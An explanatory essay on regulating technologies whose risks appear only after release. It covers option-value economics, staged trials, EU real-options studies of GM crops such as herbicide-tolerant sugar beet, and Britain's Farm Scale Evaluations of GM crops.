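# Releasing novel technologies when only release reveals their risks

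## When a technology must be released before its risks can be known

Regulators and firms usually test a new product before the public gets it. A drug goes through clinical trials and an aircraft through test flights. This works because the tests resemble ordinary use closely enough to reveal serious faults while it is still easy to redesign or refuse the product. For some technologies, the resemblance is weaker. A genetically modified (GM) crop may behave well in a greenhouse and still change how thousands of farmers spray their fields. A virus meant to kill rabbits works by spreading through wild populations, and so does a mosquito gene drive, a genetic element that passes to nearly all offspring. Millions of users send an AI model requests that its developer never thought to try. Some important harms therefore appear only after release, which may be impossible to undo.

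David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, named this difficulty the "dilemma of control" in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change while it is young, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are clear, change has become slow and expensive. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 its design and use were still easy to alter, but nobody could have foreseen the problems with air pollution or leaded petrol. Those problems are now obvious, but the system is very hard to alter. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, find that later writers on innovation policy often cite the dilemma but engage much less with the rest of his argument, which includes several proposals for getting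 around it.

Economists treat the same problem as a choice about timing. They view the power to approve a technology as a real option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to take a costly step now or later. The option is valuable because its holder can learn more before deciding. Haste is dangerous when it can cause irreversible harm, meaning harm that continues after the activity causing it has stopped. For example, weeds can stay resistant to a herbicide after farmers stop growing the crop that encouraged the resistance.

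Information about a technology's risks can come in two ways. In passive learning, it comes with time or from laboratory work, whether or not anyone releases the technology. In learning by release, it comes only if people use the technology in the world, and wider use usually brings more of it. Economists developed the case for caution with passive learning in mind, and that case changes a good deal when only release can reveal the risks.

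### The case for waiting

The argument was first made about developing wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a planner who must decide whether to develop a tract when development is permanent and its later consequences are uncertain. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. Their result, called the irreversibility effect, is that a planner who expects to learn more before the next decision should be slower to commit now than one who expects to learn nothing.

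An invented example shows the mechanism. A regulator faces two periods and does not discount the future. A technology yields a benefit of 10 in each period of full use. With probability 0.3 it also does damage of 30 a period, for a net result of −20. A period of full use is therefore worth, on average,

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.

Suppose first that the regulator will learn the truth before the second period whether or not it releases the technology. If it releases the technology fully and irreversibly at the start, it gets the average value of 1 in each period, for a total of 2. Banning use after bad news would not help, because the damage would continue and only the benefit would stop. If the regulator waits, it gets nothing in the first period and releases the technology in the second only if the news is good, which is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. Waiting is therefore better, even though the technology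 is worth having on average.

Now imagine a regulator who forgets that news is coming. It would value waiting at only 1, the average return from releasing blind in the second period. The missing 6 is the quasi-option value, the gain from keeping a choice open because information is expected before the later decision. It equals the loss that the regulator avoids in the bad case, 0.3 × 20. In general, if X stands for the uncertain net benefit of having the technology in the second period,

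quasi-option value = E[max(X, 0)] − max(E[X], 0),

where E means the average over what might turn out to be true. The left-hand term lets the regulator see X and then choose; the right-hand term makes it choose on the average. Choosing after seeing cannot do worse on average than choosing before, so the difference is never negative.

Fisher (1997) sets out this derivation in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. He notes that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have replaced uncertain benefits with their averages, though this may look irrational. He also shows that the expression has the same form as the option value in Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's theory of business investment, in which a firm decides when to sink money into a factory. Environmental economists could then borrow from a much larger body of mathematics. In their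 later models of GM crops, the caution appears as a hurdle rate, a factor above one by which benefits must exceed net irreversible costs before immediate release makes sense.

Immediate release can still be the better choice. Freeman (1984), in *The quasi-option value of irreversible development*, disputed that quasi-option value must be positive. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, traced the dispute to a confusion between quasi-option value and the net advantage of waiting. Quasi-option value is a correction to the calculation that always favours waiting. The net advantage of waiting also accounts for the first-period return lost by waiting, so it can be negative. In the invented example, a first-period return above 6 would justify immediate release, even though it is irreversible.

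Fisher and Hanemann also say that a regulator should pay no more for information than the information adds to the value of its best plan. In this example the limit is 5, because without the information the regulator would have released at once, for a value of 2. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, uses the term "quasi-option value" for this smaller quantity, so published estimates may not all measure the same thing.

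Few estimates are available to compare. The OECD chapter describes a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests by Erwin Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty justified keeping more forest but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count the forest's value to the rest of the world. Fisher and Hanemann report substantial corrections in some plausible cases. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly secure under its assumptions, but its size has to be estimated case by case.

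This effect also depends on the model's assumptions. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, allows decisions of any size over many periods and finds that, without further restrictions on the model, the prospect of news may not lead to more caution. Even in the more restricted cases he then studies, it does so only if some of the possible news is good and some is bad. A regulator who would do the same thing whatever the findings has no reason to wait for them.

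### When only release informs

Arrow, Fisher and Henry all assumed that information arrives whatever the planner does. In 1984, Freeman dropped that assumption, and Miller and Lad independently did the same in *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions*. If the planner can learn about development only by developing, then holding back keeps the choice open but leaves the planner no better informed about development.

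With that one change to the invented example, a regulator who waits learns nothing before the second period, and its best option then is to release the technology blind, which is worth 1. Irreversible full release is still worth 2, so it now beats waiting, whereas under passive learning it was much worse than waiting. If the regulator can withdraw the technology at the end of the first period, full release is worth 8. It yields 1 in the first period, while the regulator learns, and 7 in the second, because the regulator keeps the technology only if it is harmless.

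| What reveals the truth | Wait | Full release, irreversible | Full release, reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 7 | 2 | 8 |
| Only release | 1 | 2 | 8 |

Miller, Lad and Freeman's point is only that waiting becomes less valuable. The other entries do not change. Irreversible release is no safer than before, and in three cases out of ten the regulator still ends up with damage that it cannot stop.

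Fisher and Hanemann conceded that learning by development strengthens the case for some development, and wrote that seeing this hardly needs algebra. But they disputed how often this situation arises. Their example of a real case is oil off the California coast. A company finds out whether a structure holds oil in commercial quantities by drilling exploratory wells, and drilling is already a kind of development. The uncertainty there, however, concerns the project's economic benefit. In most of the decisions to which economists had applied quasi-option value, the uncertainty concerned environmental costs or the benefits of leaving nature alone, and a separate research programme could resolve it. For example, biologists can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants without felling the forest.

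This seems right for wild land, but it carries over less well to new technologies, because the object of study often doesn't exist until release. Biologists can study an existing forest, but no one can observe how farmers will manage a new crop across a whole region until they have the seed, or what a large public will do with an AI model until it is released. In *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, Charlier assumed that only an irreversible commitment can bring new information, showed that the irreversibility effect may then disappear, and used the release of genetically modified organisms as an illustration. Joshua Gans has since included the choice between learning in the laboratory and learning by adoption in a model of AI.

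*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a later theoretical paper, helps explain why the original result fails here. It finds that the irreversibility effect holds if the value of information increases with flexibility. Passive learning meets this condition, since a planner who has committed to nothing can make the most of any news. When learning requires release, the condition fails because the most flexible position, releasing nothing, produces no news.

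Graham-Tomasi accepts that Miller and Lad's point undermines the standard results, including his own, which take the flow of information as given. But he adds that learning increases with conservation in many circumstances. He does not explain how this applies to new technologies. Ecologists, for example, need to compare farmland with and without a new crop to know what it has done to farmland birds. If the crop is grown everywhere, they can no longer make that comparison, so wide use can destroy information as well as produce it.

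Most real cases mix the two kinds of learning. Laboratory work rules out some harms, but only use will reveal the rest. Fisher and Hanemann also asked how much development it takes to get that remaining information. In practice, this question matters more than whether learning by release exists.

### Starting small

If a regulator can learn as much from a small release as from a large one, it can study a technology's risks without committing to full release. It can run a staged trial, a series of increasingly large releases, each allowed only if the results of the previous one are acceptable.

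In the version of the example where only release reveals the risks, the regulator could begin with a trial at one-tenth of full scale. The trial is irreversible, so this tenth stays in use in the second period whatever happens. In the first period it earns 0.1, a tenth of the average. What happens after that depends on the kind of trial.

| Irreversible trial at one-tenth scale | First period | Second period | Total |
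|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals the truth for certain and stays small | 0.1 | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 6.4 | 6.5 |
| Stays small but detects harm only one time in ten | 0.1 | 0.7 × 10 − 0.03 × 2 − 0.27 × 20 = 1.54 | 1.64 |
| Reveals the truth for certain but spreads to full scale | 0.1 | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 | 1.1 |

The good trial recovers nearly all of the 7 that waiting was worth under passive learning. If the technology is harmless, the regulator expands it, and if it is harmful, the regulator stops with a tenth of the damage. In the weak trial, the technology is harmful with probability 0.3, but the harm comes to light in only a tenth of those cases, so the regulator detects it with probability 0.03. With probability 0.27, the technology is harmful but the regulator sees a clean result, expands, and takes the full loss. The regulator expands reasonably, because a clean result from such a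 poor test lowers the chance of harm only from 30 per cent to about 28, and at those odds the technology still looks worth having. The spreading trial gives perfect information, but too late for anyone to act on it.

Both of the bad trials are worth less than the 2 from releasing everything on the first day. They give up most of the first period's benefit and get little or no protection in exchange. The whole table fits into one formula. If *d* is the chance that the trial detects harm when there is harm, and *c* the chance that it stays contained, then

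value of the trial = 1.1 + 5.4 × *d* × *c*.

The 5.4 is the probability of harm, 0.3, times the 18 that the regulator saves by stopping at a tenth. Because the chances of detection and containment are multiplied, a trial that is certain to fail at either one is worth 1.1, however well it does at the other. With these numbers, the trial beats immediate release only if *d* × *c* exceeds one-sixth.

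The results also depend on the starting probability of harm. If it rises from 0.3 to 0.4, an average period of full use is worth −2. A regulator who could not learn more about the risks would then never release the technology, for a value of zero. The good trial is still worth 5. The spreading trial is worth −2.2, and the weak one −0.4, because a clean result would no longer persuade the regulator to expand. So when a technology looks bad on present evidence, a poor trial is worse than doing nothing, but a good trial may be the only way for the technology to come into use if it is harmless.

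Collingridge reached much the same requirements without the arithmetic. To escape the dilemma of control, he advised preferring "corrigible" decisions. In the passage that Croy quotes, he defined these as decisions where a mistake can be found quickly and cheaply, does little damage, and leaves damage that can be repaired quickly and cheaply. Applied to a staged trial, that definition amounts to asking whether a small release is informative, whether it stays small, and whether the people responsible can withdraw it.

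**How much can be learned from a small release?** Freeman assumed that even the slightest development yields full information. If so, the best trial is the smallest one possible. In the example, a fully informative and contained trial covering a share *s* of full scale is worth 7 − 5*s*, which rises as *s* shrinks towards zero. Fisher and Hanemann replied that the best size depends on the "information production function", the relation between how much one develops and how much one learns. A small trial is enough if the first few fields or users supply most of the knowledge, but the best first step may be much larger if knowledge builds up slowly.

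Small trials often miss rare harms. A harm that affects one user in 10,000 has slightly less than a one-in-ten chance of appearing even once among 1,000 users, which is about the power of the weak trial above. Some harms also appear only at large scale. If weeds evolve resistance only under heavy spraying across a region, finding no resistance in a few test plots is very little evidence about whether it will evolve after release.

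Containment measures, such as fences, buffer strips and short user lists, are meant to keep a trial from spreading beyond its site or its chosen users. They can also make the trial less informative, because they work partly by making it unlike ordinary use, and the harm may come from the conditions the trial leaves out. If an organism is meant to spread, a trial that prevents spread may not show the behaviour that most needs watching.

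**Can the people responsible withdraw it?** In the example, being able to recall the good trial adds only 0.6 to its value, because only a tenth of the damage is left to remove. If the trial has spread to full scale, being able to recall it from everywhere it has reached raises its value from 1.1 to 7.1. Recall is therefore useful mainly when containment fails, but a technology that escapes easily is often hard to recall.

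Conditional approval lets a regulator cancel permission or let it expire, depending on what monitoring finds. But ending a permit does not remove seed from the soil or delete copies of a model from other people's computers. Irreversibility also comes in degrees. The OECD chapter gives the example of a felled forest that grows back looking much the same but with a different ecology. Some obstacles to reversal are political. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a legal article on Collingridge's dilemma, stresses that established technologies attract groups with an interest in keeping them. For example, if a trial gives ten thousand farmers a profitable crop, they have a reason to oppose ending it.

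Croy's main objection to Collingridge applies to all three questions. Being able to correct a mistake costs money, for monitoring and for slower development, and a developer has to decide how much to spend. That takes some idea of which mistakes are likely and how bad they would be, which Collingridge said nobody knows at the start. In the example, someone must put numbers on *d* and *c* before the trial has run. Croy did not think this hopeless, because ignorance is seldom complete. He observed that nobody in 1908 could have foreseen what the car would do, but anyone assessing an electric car in 1990 could draw on the history of the petrol car.

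## Herbicide-tolerant sugar beet in the European Union: the real-options calculation

In 1998 the European Union (EU) stopped approving new GM crops. No law banned them, but some member states blocked new approvals until the European Commission proposed further legislation. According to Wesseler, Scatasta and Nillesen (2007), in *The Maximum Incremental Social Tolerable Irreversible Costs (MISTICs)*, one of these states' main arguments was that the crops might have irreversible costs.

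In *Biodiversity versus Transgenic Sugar Beet*, Demont, Wesseler and Tollens (2002) asked whether this de facto moratorium was right for herbicide-tolerant sugar beet. They considered the choice of an EU regulator in 1995, who could either approve the beet immediately or postpone the decision. American farmers began growing GM crops commercially a year later. The 2004 journal version of the paper reaches the same conclusion.

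Beet competes badly with weeds, which can destroy a whole harvest, so growers spray mixtures of herbicides several times a season. Monsanto and Aventis had each given beet a bacterial gene that protects it from a herbicide that kills most other plants, glyphosate for Monsanto's variety and glufosinate for Aventis's. Growers could spray the matching herbicide over the growing crop, choose the timing more freely and probably spend less. Both herbicides also do less harm to people and the environment than most of those they would replace. The main worry was that pollen would carry the new gene into wild relatives of beet and that the hybrids would invade farmland, where a later ban on the crop would not remove them.

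### From farm profits to a release rule

The calculation sorts the crop's effects by whether they stop when farmers stop growing it. W stands for the net private reversible benefits, mainly cheaper weed control and better yields, minus the higher price of the seed. A grower who goes back to ordinary beet loses only these benefits. I stands for the social irreversible costs, such as lost biodiversity, genes that have moved into wild plants, and weeds that have become resistant. R stands for the social irreversible benefits. Pesticides do some lasting damage to wildlife and farmers' health, and a crop that needs less spraying reduces that damage. Each euro of R offsets a euro of I, so the net irreversible cost is I − R.

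Because waiting can avoid a loss, W exceeding I − R is not enough to justify immediate release, but irreversible benefits weaken the case for waiting. Demont, Wesseler and Tollens, in *Irreversible costs and benefits of transgenic crops*, show this with a hypothetical farmer who needs a new planting machine to grow the tolerant beet. The machine costs €1,600 and has no resale value. After a year the farmer will learn the price of beet, which determines whether the new crop brings in an extra €300 or €100 a year from then on. The two outcomes are equally likely. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, buying the machine now is worth €400 on average, while waiting a year and buying only if the price is good is worth €636. With a one-off grant of €500, which represents R, buying now is worth €900 and waiting €864.

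In the beet model, W keeps moving for ever instead of settling after a year. Demont and colleagues assume that it follows a geometric Brownian motion, which is a random walk in percentage terms with an upward or downward drift:

dW = αW dt + σW dz.

Over a short time dt, W grows at its trend rate α and also receives a random shock dz, scaled by the volatility σ. The regulator knows today's W, but the range of possible values widens further into the future. This is a reasonable model of profits that depend on prices, yields and farm policy, and it is convenient because W can never fall below zero and the equations have an exact solution. The authors regard herbicide-tolerant beet as another step in the long improvement of weed control, so they take the trend and the volatility from the past profits of ordinary beet.

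Let F(W) be the value of the right to release the crop while the regulator has not yet used it. A standard argument from finance determines its shape. Suppose that traders can buy an asset whose value moves exactly with W. They can then combine it with the option so that the two risks cancel, and a riskless combination must earn the riskless interest rate, r. This gives the equation

½σ²W²F″ + (r − δ)WF′ − rF = 0.

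Here δ = μ − α, where μ is the return that investors demand for bearing the risk and α is the trend growth. δ measures what the regulator gives up by waiting. Since the option is worth nothing when W is zero, the solution has the form F(W) = AWᵇ, where A is a constant and b (the paper's β) is greater than one.

Two conditions fix W\*, the level of W at which the regulator should release the crop. Value matching requires that the option be worth exactly what the regulator gets by using it:

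F(W\*) = W\* − (I − R).

Smooth pasting requires that the value of waiting and the value of releasing rise at the same rate at that point:

F′(W\*) = 1.

If the two curves met at an angle, the regulator could do better by moving the release point slightly. With F = AWᵇ, smooth pasting implies that F(W\*) equals W\*/b. Value matching then becomes W\*/b = W\* − (I − R), which rearranges to

W\* = [b/(b − 1)] × (I − R).

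The regulator should release the crop if W is at least this large. The factor b/(b − 1) is the hurdle rate, and b itself comes from the interest rates and the behaviour of profits:

b = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²}.

More volatile profits bring b closer to one and raise the hurdle, because there is more to gain from waiting to see how profits turn out. The paper sets r at 4.5 per cent and μ at 10.5 per cent. With those rates and no trend growth, the hurdle rate would be 1.29 at a volatility of 20 per cent a year and 1.97 at 40 per cent. Faster trend growth also raises the hurdle, because the regulator then loses less by waiting.

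To apply the rule, the regulator still needs a figure for I, and nobody had one. Demont and colleagues therefore treated I as known while they derived the rule, and then solved the rule for it:

I\* = R + [(b − 1)/b] × W.

I\* is the largest irreversible cost at which immediate release is still justified. Wesseler and his co-authors later named it the maximum incremental social tolerable irreversible cost, or MISTIC. With this version of the rule, the regulator needs to know only whether the damage will exceed I\*, not how large it will be.

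### One euro per household

Nobody in the EU was growing tolerant beet, so Demont and colleagues also had to estimate W. They used a model of the sugar market in which growers adopt the new beet along an S-shaped curve, which rises half as fast as American farmers' adoption of herbicide-tolerant soybeans and ends at 75 per cent of the beet area. Because the EU fixed its sugar prices, consumers gain nothing in the model, and all of W goes to the growers. They left out the seed companies' profits. For R they counted €0.69 for each kilogram of pesticide that growers no longer sprayed and €77.40 for each tonne of carbon dioxide saved by fewer tractor runs.

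For the United Kingdom, W comes to €127 per hectare a year, R to €1.78 and the hurdle rate to 1.76, so

I\* = 1.78 + 127/1.76 ≈ €74 per hectare a year.

Under an ordinary cost-benefit test, which has no hurdle, the limit would have been almost €129. Over the whole area of herbicide-tolerant beet, €74 per hectare comes to about €5.1 million a year, or 24 cents per British household. The table gives Demont and colleagues' figures for several countries, in euros a year.

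| | W per hectare | R per hectare | Hurdle rate | I\* per hectare | I\* per household |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 179 | 1.05 | 1.25 | 145 | 1.09 |
| Germany | 179 | 1.57 | 1.36 | 134 | 0.75 |
| United Kingdom | 127 | 1.78 | 1.76 | 74 | 0.24 |
| Spain | 252 | 0.53 | 2.10 | 121 | 0.48 |
| Sweden | 150 | 0.18 | 3.01 | 50 | 0.31 |
| Finland | 251 | 0.74 | 3.69 | 69 | 0.46 |
| EU, average of national hurdle rates | 199 | 1.59 | 1.67 | 121 | 0.69 |
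| EU, as a single decision-maker | 199 | 1.59 | 1.04 | 192 | 1.10 |

Hurdle rates range from 1.25 in France to 3.69 in Finland, and are low in the main beet-growing countries and high towards the northern and southern edges of the EU. Tolerable costs range from €50 per hectare in Sweden and Ireland to €212 in Portugal, although the researchers borrowed a hurdle rate for Portugal because they found no data on margins there. For the EU as a whole, they preferred the hurdle rate of 1.67 because member states vote on approvals. This gives a tolerable cost of €103 million a year, or 69 cents per household. The lower hurdle rate gives €1.10 per household, and they summarised the result as about €1.

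They concluded that the moratorium was right for this crop if the average household valued its possible irreversible costs at about €1 a year or more. They doubted that households would accept the expected loss of biodiversity for less than that, citing surveys in which Europeans said they would pay to avoid GM food. But each year of delay cost growers about €169 million.

Option theory does little to explain why the famous figure of one euro per household is so small. Without any hurdle rate, W and R together come to about €170 million a year, or €1.14 for each of the EU's roughly 149 million households. The hurdle rate lowers that to €103 million, or 69 cents per household. The figure is small mainly because the profits of one crop are divided among the whole population. Divided among beet growers instead, the same €103 million is €369 per farm. The cost-benefit test depends only on whether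 the total damage would exceed €103 million a year, however many people share it.

About a year after their journal article, Demont and colleagues leaned towards the opposite conclusion using the same figures. In the chapter with the planting machine, they note that the tolerable cost of €121 per hectare is 76 times the benefit, R. Since both concern wildlife, health and climate, they find it hard to believe that the damage could be so much larger than the benefit. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because R is the price of the pesticide damage that growers avoid, while the damage, I, includes the spread of genes to wild plants and resistant weeds, neither of which can be estimated from the price of a kilogram of pesticide. The surveys don't settle how large the damage could be, because people who worry about an unreleased crop have no more evidence of its effects than anyone else.

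### What the regulator learns by waiting

In this model, waiting is valuable because the regulator learns more about how profitable beet farming will be. The trend and volatility come from growers' margins between 1973 and 1995, before anyone in Europe grew tolerant beet commercially, while I is fixed. The regulator learns passively, since growers' margins rise and fall whether or not it releases the new crop.

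Tolerant beet is worth almost the same per hectare in Spain and Finland, yet the model's limit on lasting damage is €121 per hectare in Spain and only €69 in Finland. The difference comes almost entirely from how beet margins changed over time in the two countries, and has nothing to do with the wild plants that grow there. Similarly, pooling all EU growers before measuring volatility does not make the crop safer, but it lowers the EU's hurdle rate from 1.67 to 1.04 because good years in one country offset bad years in another.

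The moratorium was about the hazard. Demont and colleagues cite more than a dozen studies of how genes might move from GM beet to bacteria or wild relatives, and report that most of them suggest field trials cannot predict what will happen once farmers grow the crop outside experimental conditions. This is a case of learning by release, which the model does not include. Britain was already trying to narrow the gap between field trials and commercial growing by running trials on working farms.

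If waiting reveals nothing about the hazard, a regulator who goes by expected values can still put the expected value of I into the rule and use I\* to choose between full release and waiting. If laboratory work could reveal more about the hazard, the hurdle rate is too low because it leaves out the value of that information. If only release could reveal more, the model lacks the option of a staged trial.

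With the paper's parameters, tolerant beet starts on less than 5 per cent of the beet area and takes over six years to reach half of its final extent. A regulator who monitored the early fields might therefore have stopped the crop while it was still rare. However, the model treats release as a single decision that the regulator never revisits. Valuing an early stop would have required the chances of detection and containment, which the paper lacked. Stopping would also have been much less useful if the tolerance gene had already established itself in wild beet.

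In a 2003 conference draft, *On the Real Option Value of Scientific Uncertainty for Public Policies*, Wesseler defined scientific uncertainty narrowly, as not knowing which random process the benefits follow. A shock to profits is permanent under geometric Brownian motion, whereas under the main alternative, mean reversion, profits drift back towards a normal level. Statistical tests cannot reliably distinguish the two because the result changes with the period studied, and scientists do not agree on a theory for choosing between them. The two processes can lead to the same advice, but sometimes one favours release and the other delay.

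Wesseler combined both processes in a single equation and reported that this uncertainty matters less than one would expect, which he took as support for using geometric Brownian motion. The draft is hard to check because it has only a note that the numerical results will follow. The beet paper defends geometric Brownian motion as the cautious choice because it gives lower tolerable costs than mean reversion. Both defences concern the path of the benefits, which a regulator could know exactly without knowing anything about gene flow.

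Demont and colleagues have a stronger answer to biologists who say that pest resistance is reversible because pests become susceptible again some time after farmers stop using a toxin. In their invented example, an insect becomes resistant to a GM maize after four years and susceptible again after three more. The episode costs €1,600, which is not recovered when the insect becomes susceptible again. Adopting the maize at once is worth €60, while waiting a year is worth €171. A harm can therefore be biologically reversible and still leave an irreversible cost that justifies delay.

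### Maize, rapeseed and wheat

Wesseler and colleagues applied the method to two GM crops in the EU, herbicide-tolerant maize and Bt maize, which makes an insecticide using a gene from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*. For Bt maize, the tolerable cost ranged from about €2 million a year in Portugal to €54 million in France. The hurdle rate for herbicide-tolerant maize, based on Dutch margins, was about 5.5, well above any in the beet paper. In every country, the tolerable cost was below €1 per person a year.

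Tolerable costs for Bt maize were at least 72 times its irreversible benefits, which they considered a good argument for immediate release. But they also saw good reasons to postpone, because the sums per person were so small. The gains went to a small group of maize farmers, while any lasting damage would fall on everyone. They thought the Commission could be called wise to delay approvals until it had rules for labelling GM products and for growing GM crops alongside others, though at a high price. Spain, which had introduced Bt maize early, gained about €135 million over some five years, and France missed gains of about €310 million.

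*Genetically Modified Herbicide Resistant Rapeseed in Germany* (Wree and Sauer, 2016) found a hurdle rate of 1.58 and a tolerable cost of €13.80 per citizen. The method is similar to that of the beet and maize studies, but the cost looks many times larger because it is a total for all future years, whereas the earlier figures are annual. At the paper's discount rate of 8.19 per cent, €13.80 is equivalent to about €1.13 a year. This total also assumes that the GM crop yields 10 per cent more than ordinary rapeseed. Without that gain, which Wree and Sauer admit is uncertain, the total falls to €7.28, or about 60 cents a year.

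Wree and Sauer's *High-Yielding Genetically Modified Wheat in Germany* gives totals of between €7.75 and €12.78 per citizen. The range covers three options for farmers, who could harvest more from the same land, or grow the same amount on less land and either leave the rest uncultivated or plant it with legumes. The calculation assumes a 28 per cent higher yield, which plant scientists had measured in small plots inside glasshouses, so even the benefit could be confirmed only by growing the wheat more widely.

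Once the totals are converted to annual sums, the results for different crops are fairly close. This is weak confirmation because the studies all divide farmers' gains from one crop among a whole population, and none estimates the irreversible cost. Wree and Sauer add that a general assessment of GM crops would have to sum the thresholds for all of them. This matters if people object to genetic modification as such, since a single objection worth €1 a year could otherwise be counted against each crop separately and justify rejecting them all. Other economists have used the same threshold for Golden Rice to study the cost of delay.

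### New genomic techniques

In 2012 German farmers gained access to Clearfield rapeseed, a conventionally bred herbicide-resistant variety. Wree and Sauer point out that it behaves in the field much like genetically modified (GM) herbicide-resistant rapeseed, which remained banned. They infer that EU opposition to GM crops has more to do with how breeders produce the plants than with what happens when farmers grow them.

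Newer breeding methods made that distinction harder to maintain. New genomic techniques, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9, can change a plant's own DNA at chosen points. Purnhagen and Wesseler, in *EU Regulation of New Plant Breeding Technologies and Their Possible Economic Implications*, explain that a 2018 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice placed most of the new methods under the existing GM rules. In July 2023, the Commission proposed separate rules and published an *Impact Assessment Report* with them.

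In a recent article in the *European Review of Agricultural Economics*, Kardung, Ambrogio and Cingiz use a real-options model to compare five main ways of regulating these plants with the existing GM procedure. They model a plant breeder's decision whether to invest in developing a crop, whereas the beet paper models a regulator's decision whether to release one. They find that the existing procedure is a high barrier to investment and that all five alternatives could lower it, depending on how the EU designs the authorisation process. These findings do not settle how much irreversible damage society should tolerate.

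On 4 December 2025, negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament provisionally agreed on new rules for plants made with new genomic techniques. The Parliament adopted the rules on 17 June 2026. Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) calls them the most radical change to EU regulation of GM organisms in three decades. Some plants will be exempt from the GM rules and others will need a less demanding risk assessment, depending on the number and type of changes to their DNA. Wolff's *EU provisionally approves framework for new genomic technique plants from 2028* gives 2028 as the start of the new system. With fewer checks before release, more of the evidence about these plants will have to come from their use. *Enforcement Under Uncertainty* (Simonetti, Cingiz and Wesseler, 2026) applies real options to regulation after release.

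## Britain's Farm Scale Evaluations: testing in farmers' fields before approval

EU law required developers to test a GM crop in stages before selling it. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) notes that living organisms can reproduce and cross borders, and that the "effects of such releases on the environment may be irreversible". It therefore sets out a step-by-step principle, under which developers may reduce containment and increase the scale of release gradually, but only if evaluation of the earlier steps indicates that they can take the next one. A GM organism also needs satisfactory field tests in ecosystems that its use could affect before it goes on sale.

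The directive also limits consent to sell a GM organism to ten years before renewal and requires the holder to monitor for delayed and unforeseen effects. During a trial, the authorities can suspend or end the release if new information bears significantly on its risks. The legislators addressed retrieval only by writing that "means should be sought" to make it easier to control or retrieve the organisms if the risk is severe.

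The principle does not specify how large each step should be or how much evidence justifies the next. Britain was already working on that problem when the directive passed in March 2001. Its Farm Scale Evaluations compared GM herbicide-tolerant crops with ordinary ones on working farms before any farmer could grow the GM crops commercially.

### Why small plots were not enough

Developers had been testing these crops for years, and a briefing for the UK Parliament dates the first British field trials of herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape to 1989. In *Some personal remarks on the Farm Scale Evaluations of GMHT crops*, Squire, one of the scientists who ran the farm-scale trials, recalls that small-plot comparisons all pointed to very small or negligible ecological effects from the tolerance trait itself. The concern was about how farmers would use the trait.

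British farmland had been losing wildlife for decades as farmers moved from spring-sown to autumn-sown cereals and used more herbicides, which killed a wider range of plants. Farmers grow beet, maize and oilseed rape as break crops between years of cereals. Squire describes these crops as probably the last general opportunity for broadleaved weeds to rebuild their numbers, and those weeds feed insects and birds. Glyphosate and glufosinate, the herbicides that the GM crops tolerate, can kill large weeds late in the season that other products miss. English Nature, the government's conservation adviser, and the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds feared that killing these weeds would harm farmland wildlife even more.

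The government commissioned three research institutes to find out, and they began work in April 1999. Commercial introduction had to wait for the results (Firbank and Forcella, *Science*, 2000).

### A field cut in half

*An introduction to the farm-scale evaluations of genetically modified herbicide-tolerant crops* describes a test of the hypothesis that managing a GM crop and managing its conventional equivalent have the same effect on the numbers and variety of weeds and invertebrates. Researchers divided each field in two and randomly chose which half would get the GM variety. Both halves had the same weather and much the same soil and history, so a consistent difference between them probably came from how the farmer managed the crop. Commercial farmers managed the conventional half as they normally would and followed the manufacturers' recommendations on the GM half.

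The evaluations consisted of four separate experiments. *Automated Discovery of Food Webs from Ecological Data Using Logic-Based Machine Learning*, a later study that used the data, gives 66 fields of beet, 68 of maize, 67 of spring-sown rape and 65 of winter-sown rape. Other papers give slightly different totals. Gray, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Ecological plasticity governs ecosystem services in multilayer networks*, describe how the team sampled the spring-sown crops. The team caught beetles in pitfall traps along lines running in from the field edge, and slugs and snails in baited refuges. They also trapped falling weed seed, and took soil samples before sowing and after harvest. They kept the soil in a greenhouse for 18 weeks to see what came up.

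Most of these fields covered between 2 and 10 hectares. If the winter rape fields were similar, the whole programme put GM crops on between about 270 and 1,330 hectares. As a first step, that area is small compared with a national crop but very large for an ecological experiment. *Design, analysis and statistical power of the Farm-Scale Evaluations* (Perry, Rothery and colleagues, 2003) reports that the programme had more than three times the replication of any of 82 comparable earlier experiments.

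The team needed so many fields because weeds vary greatly from farm to farm. A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect exists, much like *d* in the invented example of a staged trial. Rothery (2003), in *Design of the farm-scale evaluations of genetically modified herbicide-tolerant crops*, calculated that about 60 fields per crop over three years would be enough to detect differences "of ecological significance" in the plants and invertebrates within fields. The trials had no comparable power to detect a change in the number of birds in a county.

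### Fewer weeds in beet and rape, more in maize

In October 2003 the team published the results for the three spring-sown crops. The GM halves of the beet and rape fields had far fewer weeds late in the season. According to *GM Oilseed and Beet Damaging to Biodiversity* (2003), a summary of the papers by the campaign group Third World Network, the mass of weeds in GM beet was one-sixth of that in conventional beet, and the mass in GM rape was about one-third of that in conventional rape.

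Squire attributes the difference to the timing of the sprays. Farmers spray conventional beet and rape mostly around sowing, which kills the main flush of weed seedlings. Weeds that come up later usually survive below the crop canopy, grow to a moderate size and shed seed. In the GM halves, farmers could spray over the growing crop and kill these late weeds too. The few survivors were smaller and produced little or no seed.

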